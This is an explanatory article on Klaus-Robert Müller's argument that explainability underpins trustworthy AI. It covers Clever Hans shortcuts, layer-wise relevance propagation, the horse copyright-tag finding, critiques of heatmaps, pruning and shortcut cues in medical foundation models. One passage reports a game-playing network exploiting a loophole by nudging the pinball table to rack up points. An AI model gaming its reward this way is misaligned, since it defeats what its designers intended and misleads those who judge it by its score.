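# Klaus-Robert Müller's case for explainability as a foundation of trustworthy AI

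## Müller's argument and the method behind it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of machine learning whose methods show people which features of an input, or which internal parts of a model, led to the model's output. These methods are needed because a large neural network computes its answer from millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it gave that answer. Researchers therefore call such a model a black box. Klaus-Robert Müller, a professor of machine learning in Berlin, has worked on this problem for more than a decade. He holds that high accuracy on a test does not show that an AI system deserves trust, and that people should inspect how the system reaches its answers before trusting it, above all in medicine and other fields where a mistake can do serious harm.

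Müller studied physics in Karlsruhe and took a doctorate in theoretical computer science there in 1992. He has held the chair of machine learning at TU Berlin since 2006 and is also a distinguished professor at Korea University in Seoul, according to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*. He directs BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, with Volker Markl. He has twice left for a year to lead a team, at Google Brain in 2020/21 and at Google DeepMind in 2024/25, according to Berlin Science Week's *Klaus-Robert Müller*. His research covers statistical learning theory, brain-computer interfaces, chemistry and the analysis of tissue images.

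Müller is concerned with what machine learning researchers call the Clever Hans effect, in which a model gives right answers by relying on a cue that has nothing to do with the task. The effect is named after a horse that a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and a commission that looked for a trick in 1904 found none. Three years later the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not.

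### The argument in steps

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the argument in its plainest form. Wojciech Samek, who heads the AI department of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, is Müller's co-author on much of this work. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Test data share the artefacts of the training data. An artefact is a feature that the collection or preparation of the data left behind, such as a watermark or a scanner label. Developers often gather one collection and split it in two, so whatever crept into one part crept into the other. This is an empirical claim, and it can fail when someone tests the model on data from elsewhere.
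2. Accuracy therefore cannot separate a sound strategy from a lucky one. This step is logical. If every horse picture in the test set carries a copyright tag and no other picture does, a model that detects horses and a model that detects tags give the same answers and earn the same score. If only some of the pictures carry the tag, the scores may differ, but the total still does not show how much of it the tag earned.
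3. The difference appears only after deployment. This is empirical again, since it depends on whether the cue and the object come apart in use.
4. So people must inspect the strategy beforehand. This is a practical conclusion. It needs two further premises: that failure would be costly, and that inspection can find the flaw.

Samek and Müller make a stronger claim about deployment than their argument needs. They write that Clever Hans predictors "will certainly fail if deployed to the real-world", where boats sit on trailers and wolves stand on bare ground. But a model that detects copyright tags fails only if the tags disappear. If a hospital keeps the same scanner and labels, a flawed model might give right answers there for years. Its success would still depend on a circumstance that nobody had checked and that could change without notice.

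In a longer review with Müller as last author, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, report a consensus that accuracy alone "may not be sufficient in practice". They also work through a case that shows how loosely accuracy and strategy hang together. They trained a network to sort photographs of faces into eight age groups, and it picked the exact group 56.5% of the time. Its heatmaps, images that colour each pixel by its share in the decision, showed that a broad smile counted against the group aged 60 and over. So the researchers added a round of training on about 260,000 photographs of celebrities, assuming that older people smile more often in those. Accuracy rose to 63.0% and the smile stopped counting against old age. But the network now used the glasses of older men as a cue instead. A developer who watched only the accuracy would have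 seen nothing but progress. (Glasses do go with age in real life, of course. Whether they are a legitimate cue is a judgement about the task, and no heatmap supplies it.)

The step from "accuracy is not enough" to "inspect the model's reasons" needs more support than the rest of the argument. Pfungst tested the horse from the outside, using blinders and changing who asked the questions, and similar tests can work for AI. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which Müller co-wrote, warn that cross-validation, which tests a model repeatedly on held-out parts of the same data, does not detect such flaws. Yet in one of their cases, comparing accuracy between two data sources also exposed the flaw. Müller's side can fairly reply that this comparison works only if somebody recorded where the data came from and thought to look, whereas an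 explanation can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. Samek and Müller note that in the extreme case one test image is enough. This is a reason to use explanations as well as outside tests.

A clean heatmap does not prove that a model is sound. Samek and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from certifying it, since certification would have to cover every possible input and explanations cover only those that somebody has looked at. They add that a right and a wrong strategy can produce the same explanation, and that an adversary can manipulate explanations. Inspection can therefore give people a much stronger reason to reject a model than to accept it.

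Müller is less clear about how widely the demand should apply. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a paper with Samek and Thomas Wiegand, he limited it to certain applications, such as medicine, where wrong decisions can be very harmful. Samek and Müller likewise exempt phone cameras and online translation, where failures do little damage. A press release on his group's experiments, dated 11 March 2019 in TU Berlin's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), goes further. In the Fraunhofer HHI version (2019), Müller describes making AI more robust, explainable and secure as "an essential prerequisite for general use of AI". General use would include phone cameras, so the papers state the demand more carefully than the press release does.

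The word "trust" is also ambiguous here. Besides legal duties to explain, Samek and Müller give two reasons why explanations help people trust a system. A doctor can use an explanation to verify a decision, and receiving one usually makes people feel better, even a patient who lacks the knowledge to check it. The Clever Hans argument supports only the trust that comes from checking, because an explanation may comfort a patient even when the diagnosis rests on the wrong features.

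### Explanations as a tool of discovery

Müller also sees a scientific use for explanations that has little to do with safety. If a model predicts well, a scientist can examine which patterns it uses and perhaps learn something about genes, molecules or the brain. Samek and Müller write that in the sciences, identifying these patterns often matters more than the prediction. For this reason, many scientists long kept to linear models, whose weights they could read directly, even though the predictions were less accurate.

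In an example from speech, Samek and colleagues trained a network to tell male from female speakers in recordings of spoken digits. On the raw sound wave it reached 91.74% accuracy, but the heatmaps showed only that it used the outer edge of the wave, which is hard to interpret. They then trained a different network on spectrograms of the recordings, which show the frequencies present at each moment, and accuracy rose to 95.87%. The heatmaps now highlighted the lowest fundamental frequencies for men and the harmonics just above them for women. Phoneticians already knew this, so the example shows that the method can recover a known fact.

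Researchers who look for insight in a model's explanations also have to look for flaws, because an unexpected feature in a heatmap may be a finding or an artefact. Somebody who knows the subject has to work out which. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend complex models to scientists once a check has ruled out Clever Hans strategies.

Müller's recent public appearances put more emphasis on the scientific use of explainability. The abstract of his June 2024 seminar in Singapore, NTU's *Explainable AI for Obtaining Insight*, still lists both purposes, extracting insight and detecting artefacts and bugs. The abstract for his Vienna lecture of 22 September 2026, in ISTA's *AI for the Sciences*, mentions explanation only as a way "to further our understanding". In a video portrait of July 2026, he talks about discovery and says that bringing AI into the sciences has a more lasting effect because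 "you're giving the gold miners shovels" (quoted in the press release, Hector Fellow Academy's *New Video Portrait*, 2026). The press office, not Müller, wrote the release's sentences about transparency being crucial in medicine, where trust in a diagnosis depends on explaining it. The academy also wrote the text on the video's page, Hector Fellow Academy's *AI in Science* (2026), including the question of why AI needs to be explainable.

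### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

Most of this work is based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which a team led by Müller and Samek developed in 2015, according to BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*. LRP is a post-hoc method, meaning that it is applied after training to a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. It passes the model's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the input features.

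A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In the common type, each neuron multiplies the activations from the layer below by weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum if it is positive. To apply LRP, one first runs the network forwards and stores all the activations. The output neuron then receives a relevance equal to its score, and the division works down from there, one layer at a time. Write $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ for the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $R_k$ for the relevance that $k$ has already received. The basic rule is:

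$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

The fraction is the part of neuron $k$'s input that came from neuron $j$. Neuron $j$ gets that part of $R_k$, and adds up what it gets from all the neurons above it. For any one $k$ the fractions sum to 1, so no relevance appears or disappears on the way down, and the relevances in every layer sum to the output score $f(x)$:

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = \dots = f(x)$$

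Samek and colleagues compare this conservation rule to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, by which the current into a junction equals the current out. The rule holds exactly only in a network without bias terms, which are constants that a neuron adds to its sum whatever the input. A bias term absorbs some of the relevance, so that share never reaches a pixel.

In an invented example, a network gives a photograph a "horse" score of 8, the sum of contributions from two neurons. One responds to the animal's shape and contributes 2 (activation 1 × weight 2). The other responds to a copyright tag and contributes 6 (activation 2 × weight 3). Relevance is divided in proportion to these contributions, so the shape neuron receives 2/8 × 8 = 2 and the tag neuron receives 6/8 × 8 = 6, or 75% of the total. The same rule applies one layer down. If two patches of the tag supply 1.5 and 0.5 of the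 tag neuron's activation of 2, they receive 4.5 and 1.5 of its relevance of 6. The total is still 8, and the heatmap shows a bright tag beside a faint horse. Cropping out the tag lowers the score to 2.

The shares are harder to read when something counts against the horse. If a background contributes −4, the score falls to 4, and the basic rule assigns 50% to the shape, 150% to the tag and −100% to the background. A variant called LRP-γ shrinks the negative shares by replacing each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma w^+$, where $w^+$ equals $w$ if $w$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 the shares become 33%, 100% and −33%; as γ grows they approach 25%, 75% and 0. The total stays the same, but the heatmap changes, so whoever chooses the rule partly determines what the heatmap shows. Samek and colleagues advise users to try several settings. That is sensible, though a user who stops at the most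 readable heatmap may only have found the one that matches their expectations.

Conservation doesn't determine which heatmap is right either, since spreading the 8 evenly over every pixel would also satisfy it. Researchers therefore use a test called pixel-flipping, in which they delete pixels in order of relevance and measure how fast the score falls. Samek and colleagues found that it fell much faster with LRP's ranking than with a random one. But a method can do well on this test and still miss much of the pattern. Integrated Gradients, a rival method, produced the steepest early drop by finding the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, yet with 10% of the pixels gone the picture still looked almost intact to a person. LRP's clearest advantage was speed. It produced 204 explanations per second on a standard image network, against 5.8 for Integrated Gradients, which makes it practical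 to compute heatmaps for a whole dataset.

### From pixels to concepts and language models

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but people have to guess what the network recognised there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) extended LRP to address this problem in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, a paper Müller did not co-write. The method follows only the relevance that passes through a chosen internal part of the network. It then collects the images in which that part mattered most, so that a person can see what they have in common.

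In a network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers found a filter that responded to fine white lettering. The network used it to recognise safes, whistles, mops and can openers, because many of those pictures carried watermarks. It also used the filter for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, where thin white lines are a valid cue, so deleting the filter would also remove a useful cue. After switching off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark on one picture of a safe, they concluded that the watermark had contributed to the answer but had not decided it, so finding a Clever Hans cue is not enough to show that the output depends on it.

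They also tested whether explanations help people. Participants had to judge from an explanation whether a black border around an image had influenced a model. With the new method, they were right in 89.1% of cases where the border had influenced the model and 72.6% of cases where it had not. With Integrated Gradients, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to chance. Yet the participants who used Integrated Gradients reported the highest confidence, around 77%. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build trust simply by providing explanations.

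*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), again without Müller, presents a way to search for such cues deliberately. For each neuron, SemanticLens gathers the image patches that activate it most and feeds them to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, which represents pictures and text in one common space. The average position of the patches represents the neuron. A user can then type "watermark" and get the neurons closest to that word. When the researchers audited 26 ImageNet classes this way, they found that the network used spurious or background features for every one, such as snow for "shovel". For "ox", they also tested the effect on the output. Generated pictures with only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person scored clearly lower for "ox" than pictures of real oxen. When the pictures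 combined all three without an ox, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

LRP had to be changed for language models because they use an operation called attention, which multiplies activations by one another and so leaves no fixed weight to put into the basic rule. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues worked out rules for this case in 2024, under the name AttnLRP. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) uses these rules to estimate how many layers of a model must process a piece of text before the text has made nearly all of its contribution to the answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies LRP to wrong answers on realistic benchmarks and maps how relevance flows between a model's internal states from layer to layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a general version that works on the record of operations that standard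 software keeps for any model, so LRP does not have to be rewritten for each new design.

Two projects from May 2026 use relevance scores to change what a model does. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* scores the pieces of a model's input while the model is producing an answer, to reduce invented content. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* assigns relevance to the model's parameters to guide training on new tasks. Both use the scores directly in a computation, so neither needs the human inspector on whom Müller's argument depends.

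## Horse photographs with a copyright tag

The best-known flawed strategy found by looking at heatmaps involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, with Müller as last author, examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-standing benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The classifiers had to recognise 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats, trains and aeroplanes.

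### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

One classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that measures small patterns of edges, summarises them separately for eight areas of each picture and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, which the researchers trained further on PASCAL photographs. They compared average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. The network was clearly better over all 20 classes, at 72.12% against 59.99%. For horses the two were almost level, with the network at 81.60% and the Fisher vector model at 80.45%.

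The network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About one-fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag and came from the same online archive, but nobody had noticed this in almost a decade.

The researchers then changed the cue, roughly as Pfungst had done with the real horse. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the picture as a horse. These tests are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show directly that the Fisher vector model's output depended on the tag.

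A test score can hide a model's reliance on the tag, as an invented example shows. A test contains 100 horse pictures, 20 of them with a tag. One model finds 60 of the 80 untagged horses by their shape and all 20 tagged ones by the tag, so it scores 80%. A second model finds 80 horses by shape alone and gets the same score. Cropping out the tags would lower the first model's score to 60% if it had nothing else to go on in those 20 pictures, while the second model would still score 80%. The first model would still find 75% of horses in new photographs resembling the 80 untagged ones, so the size of the drop also depends on how hard the tagged pictures are without their tags. These figures also leave out any tagged cars that the first model would call horses.

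The researchers suggest two reasons why only the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. The model summarizes each area of the picture separately, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to exploit, and the training set was small and uniform. The network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses and could reuse what it had learned there.

### Boats, trains and video games

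The Fisher vector model recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Boats that blocked the view of the water even counted as evidence against the label "boat". According to the TU Berlin press release, the system recognised trains by the rails.

Water differs from a copyright tag as a cue because boats actually float on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise only from how someone collected the data. A copyright tag is the second kind and is useless outside the collection. Water is a reasonable clue for sorting holiday pictures but not for finding wrecks.

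Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that played Atari video games. In Pinball, the network moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball rolled over the switch repeatedly. It never needed the flippers, which showed no relevance in the heatmaps. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few such shoves. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the researchers computed heatmaps at 200 stages of training. Relevance grew first on the ball and then on the paddle. After roughly 40 stages, the network began to dig tunnels at the sides of the wall, an efficient strategy that human players also use, and relevance on the tunnels rose too. But after losing a ball, the fully trained networks failed to press the button that launches a new one.

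In the press release, Samek presents both games as examples of intelligent play, but the paper lists the nudging in Pinball as the abuse of a loophole. The nudging isn't quite a Clever Hans case either, because the network earned exactly the points it had learned to earn, and the fault lay in what the game rewarded.

### How SpRAy sorts heatmaps

Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps with care. The study therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups them so that a person only has to look at a few typical ones. It works as follows:

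1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small grid, 20 × 20 in the study.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most, and look for groups that have many links inside and few to the outside.
4. Show a person examples from each group, so that they can judge whether the strategy makes sense.

The third step uses a standard piece of mathematics. Let $W$ be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be a diagonal table with the number of links of each heatmap. The number of zero eigenvalues of

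$$L = D - W$$

equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few stray links, so in practice one looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

SpRAy found four groups in how the Fisher vector model identified horses: horses with riders, tags in portrait pictures, tags in landscape pictures, and hurdles with other riding equipment. The same analysis of the photographs found only one group, so the differences came from the model's strategies, not from how the pictures looked overall.

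People had already found the tag by hand, though, so the aeroplane pictures are better evidence that SpRAy can reveal artefacts nobody suspects. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. SpRAy put the heatmaps that highlighted the strips in a group of their own, and changing the padding strongly changed the network's output. The artefact came from the researchers' own preparation of the data and affected the better of the two models. It probably helped that the strips were always at the edge. A cue that moves around or covers the whole picture should be harder to find by comparing heatmaps position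 by position.

### Müller's remark about half of all AI systems

In the TU Berlin press release, Müller goes far beyond these cases. He says "it is quite conceivable that as many as half of the AI systems" in use rely implicitly or explicitly on Clever Hans strategies. The release gives no data for this figure, and the study could not have supplied any, because it covered two image classifiers and a number of game-playing networks, not a sample of systems in use. The figure is a guess, and Müller hedged it as one. He then calls for a systematic examination.

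The figure also depends on what counts as relying on a cue. Given the results of the SemanticLens audit, half may be too low if any use of a background feature counts, but the share could be much smaller if a system counts only when its answers fail without the cue. Müller also calls such systems "completely useless in practice". If both statements were true, half of the AI in use in 2019 would have been useless, which is hard to believe.

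Later collections of cases show that the problem is widespread, but they can't show what share of all systems have it, because they include only failures that somebody found. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, for example, lists cases from many fields, including pneumonia models that relied on hospital identifiers and a model of sheet-metal production that used production speed instead of the forces applied.

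### Whether heatmaps reveal artefacts nobody suspects

Müller's argument holds only if inspection works even when the inspector doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the artefact to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

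When the tag was in the picture, the flawed networks' heatmaps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, these heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from sound networks, which did not use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a flaw. None of the heatmap methods reliably exposed the blur.

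The team also compared heatmaps for pictures without the artefact, the only kind a user may have, and concluded that they did not reliably warn of the flaw. The results are less clear than this conclusion suggests. On hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 between flawed and sound networks, which is weak on the paper's own scale. But a user who has only the flawed network cannot make this comparison.

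Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had no warning about artefacts gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with them, so the explanations made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject it. Among those who had been warned, only users of TCAV, which tests a model for a concept that the user names, gave a median rating as low as 2.

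The experiment did not include LRP or SpRAy, so it doesn't show how Müller's own tools would have done. The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also suggests that some explanations may be effective for unknown artefacts. A systematic search can find an unknown artefact if it is in the user's pictures and nobody has noticed it, as with the aeroplanes, but no heatmap can highlight an artefact that the pictures don't contain.

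### Whether a highlighted feature is one the model uses

A more basic doubt is whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a "sanity check" that replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the top layer, to see whether the heatmap changes. If it stays much the same, the method seems insensitive to what the network learned. LRP did poorly on this test.

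Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, with Müller among them, replied that the test rewards the wrong thing. It compares patches of the two heatmaps, $A$ and $B$, with a similarity score that contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much the patches vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each varies, and $C_2$ is a constant. If both patches are unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the factor is small whenever the patches vary a lot. The test then registers a large change, so a method that produces pure noise gets a top score. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant however the upper layers change, and a faithful heatmap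 should show this both before and after randomisation.

Müller's group has an interest in defending LRP, its own method, but that doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct. In a test much like pixel-flipping, Binder and colleagues also found that several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the simple gradient methods that had passed the sanity check. They accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights. Their reply removes a reason to discard LRP, but it doesn't show that LRP can find artefacts.

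Another paper that Müller co-wrote makes trouble for LRP. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, studied features that help a model although they have no statistical relation to the answer. In the simplest case, a model has to recover a signal $s$ from two measurements:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

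The second measurement contains only the disturbance $d$ and no information about $s$, but the model needs it to remove $d$ from the first. In medicine, $x_1$ might be a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A good model corrects for sex, so an explanation highlights sex, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

The researchers built small artificial images on this principle and found that most methods assigned relevance to pixels unrelated to the answer. LRP assigned more relevance to a corner with only the disturbance than to one with only the signal. A defender of LRP can answer that the model does use those pixels, and that LRP is supposed to explain the model. That is a good answer for somebody debugging a model, though it means that a highlighted feature need not be a Clever Hans cue. The answer is much weaker when scientists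 use explanations to learn about the disease.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) returned to the watermark problem. Their co-authors Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe had also written the suppressor paper with Müller. They trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks trained under the first condition learned the shortcut. Their area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

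The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. All five methods, including two versions of LRP with the 2019 settings, highlighted the watermark whenever it was in the test picture, even for networks trained on pictures without it. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in the relevance assigned to that area, while its link to one class in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

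This is the most direct challenge to the horse story, but it doesn't overturn it, because in 2019 the researchers also cut out the tag and pasted it onto a car, and those tests don't depend on any heatmap. It does weaken the idea that a highlighted watermark is enough to show that a model relies on it. One possible objection is that Clark and colleagues ignored whether relevance was positive or negative, and Binder and colleagues report that dropping the signs made another method fail the 2018 check. Trusting several methods because they agree doesn't help either. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue on philosophical grounds that methods can agree and all be wrong, so each method must first prove consistent across related cases. The five methods that all highlighted an unused watermark are a good example of such agreement.

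### Pruning what clean data do not use

Müller's group has an answer for artefacts that are missing from the user's data, and it doesn't require anyone to find them. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a user who receives a finished model and has only a few clean pictures. The predictions are right and the heatmaps look sensible, but the model still contains a flaw. Their remedy is to weaken whatever the model does not use on the clean pictures. They multiply the activation $a_i$ of each neuron by

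$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the neuron's average squared activation on the clean data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. With $\lambda = 1$, a neuron that responds to horses and has an average of 9 keeps 90% of its activation. A neuron that responds only to tags has an average of 0 and falls silent. Since one neuron often serves several purposes, an improved version applies the same formula to combinations of neurons that tend to vary together.

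The medical test used photographs of skin lesions with eight possible diagnoses. Some pictures of harmless moles showed coloured patches, which most likely came from medical staff, according to BIFOLD's *Pruning Clever-Hans strategies*. The researchers trained a network on all the pictures, removed those with patches from the data used for pruning, and pasted a patch onto every test picture. The improved version raised accuracy on these test pictures by more than 10 percentage points without lowering it on clean ones. Retraining the network on clean pictures left it about as easy to fool as before. No method completely removed the effect of the patches.

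Pruning can also reduce accuracy. In a test with film reviews, the researchers added the same harmless sentence to a quarter of the positive reviews in training. When they then added it to every test review, the original model's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the pruned model's was 88.8%. On ordinary reviews, though, pruning lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 90.1%. In a task with mountain bikes, none of the methods improved accuracy on pictures with the artefact. A pruned model for finding blond people in photographs found more of the blond men but fewer of the people in hats. Their hair was partly hidden, so the model had needed weaker cues to find them.

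The formula cannot distinguish an artefact from a rare but useful feature. If the clean pictures include no example of an unusual tumour, pruning may weaken the neurons that would recognise it. Pruning also fails to remove an artefact that somebody overlooked in the "clean" pictures. Explanations play a smaller part than the argument for inspection would suggest. The formula uses only activations, and in the main experiments the researchers treated every correctly classified clean picture as if a person had approved its explanation.

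Users must also decide how much accuracy to give up. Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a loss of 1% to 5% on clean data as a rule of thumb, because users don't have the pictures with the artefact that they would need to measure the benefit.

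## Chest X-rays and tumour tissue

A medical AI system can acquire a Clever Hans strategy before anyone has trained it on a disease. Developers often have few labelled scans, so they start from a foundation model already trained on a large collection of images through unsupervised learning, which needs no labels for the medical task. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kauffmann and colleagues looked for flaws in such models.

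### COVID X-rays from two sources

The researchers recreated the shortage of COVID X-rays in the early months of the pandemic. They took 2,597 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collected between 1992 and 2015, so none showed COVID. They then added 535 images from a newer public collection on the website GitHub, 342 with COVID and 193 without. The NIH images came from a single hospital and looked much alike, while the GitHub images came from many places.

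They ran the images through PubMedCLIP, a foundation model adapted to medical pictures and their captions, and trained a simple linear classifier on the numbers it produced. Overall accuracy, with both classes counted equally, looked good, but it differed sharply between the two sources:

| Test images | Accuracy | COVID-free images classified as COVID |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| NIH only | 100% | 0% |
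| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |

The 40% error rate comes from only 25 images, 10 of which the classifier got wrong, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Still, the classifier made no mistakes on the 45 NIH images, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The overall score didn't reveal the problem because most of the COVID-free test images came from the NIH, and the classifier could get those right just by recognising their source.

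### How BiLRP explains a similarity

Ordinary LRP starts from an output score, such as the score for "horse". A foundation model of this kind has no such score. It turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, its representation, and two images count as similar if the products of their matching numbers add up to a large total:

$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

BiLRP, an extension of LRP, divides this total among pairs of patches, one from each image. For every number $k$ in the representation, it computes an LRP heatmap of each image. It then multiplies each patch's share in one heatmap by each patch's share in the other, and adds up the products over all $k$:

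$$R_{ij} = \sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\, R_j^{(k)}(x')$$

A large $R_{ij}$ means that patch $i$ of the first image and patch $j$ of the second together make the images similar. In an invented example, the representation has two numbers. One depends only on a printed label and is 3 for the first X-ray and 2 for the second. The other depends only on the lungs and is 1 for both. The similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and BiLRP assigns 6 of the 7, or 86%, to the pair of labels.

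For pairs of COVID X-rays, BiLRP traced the similarity to text-like annotations that appeared on both images. LRP heatmaps of the classifier also highlighted annotations. Marks in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID, but the COVID-free GitHub images had different marks from the NIH images, which would explain why the classifier so often misclassified them.

The 2019 study removed the horse tag and ran the classifier again, but the researchers did not run this test with the X-ray annotations. Since heatmaps can highlight a mark that a model doesn't use, the evidence against PubMedCLIP is weaker than in the horse case.

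### Trucks, fish and factory parts

The same team did run such a test on CLIP, the general model that PubMedCLIP is based on. CLIP learned by matching internet pictures to their captions. The researchers compared it with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same picture, and with an ordinary supervised network. The tasks were to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish.

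BiLRP showed that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a text logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the truck itself. When the researchers put a logo on every truck picture, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and the other models lost less than one percentage point. "Garbage truck" then made up 55.1% of CLIP's wrong answers, compared with less than 15% for the others.

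In pictures of fish, all three unsupervised models responded to the people holding the fish. CLIP focused on faces, while Barlow Twins and SimCLR focused on bodies. On pictures with people, reweighted to balance the kinds of fish, Barlow Twins' score fell from 83.1% to 75.6% and SimCLR's from 82.2% to 78.6%. But SimCLR scored only 78.4% on pictures without people, so its drop is poor evidence that people were the problem. The pattern of errors is more convincing. For both models, over 70% of the errors on pictures with people went to the six kinds of fish that people most often pose with, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

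Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these flaws more to the training methods than to the data. Text and faces help a model match a picture to its caption, and a person in the middle of a picture is enough to match two crops of it. This is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other models, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of training method and data.

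To correct CLIP, the researchers switched off the internal channels that responded most to text. With five channels off, accuracy rose to 85.0% on the pictures with logos and from 85.0% to 85.2% on the original pictures. With 20 channels off, both accuracies fell to 81.2%. The researchers did not try this on PubMedCLIP, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced the false COVID diagnoses.

The study also covered anomaly detection, in which a model learns from intact products and flags whatever differs from them. A simple detector, D2Neighbors, scores a new image $x$ by its distance to the stored images $u_j$:

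$$f(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2$$

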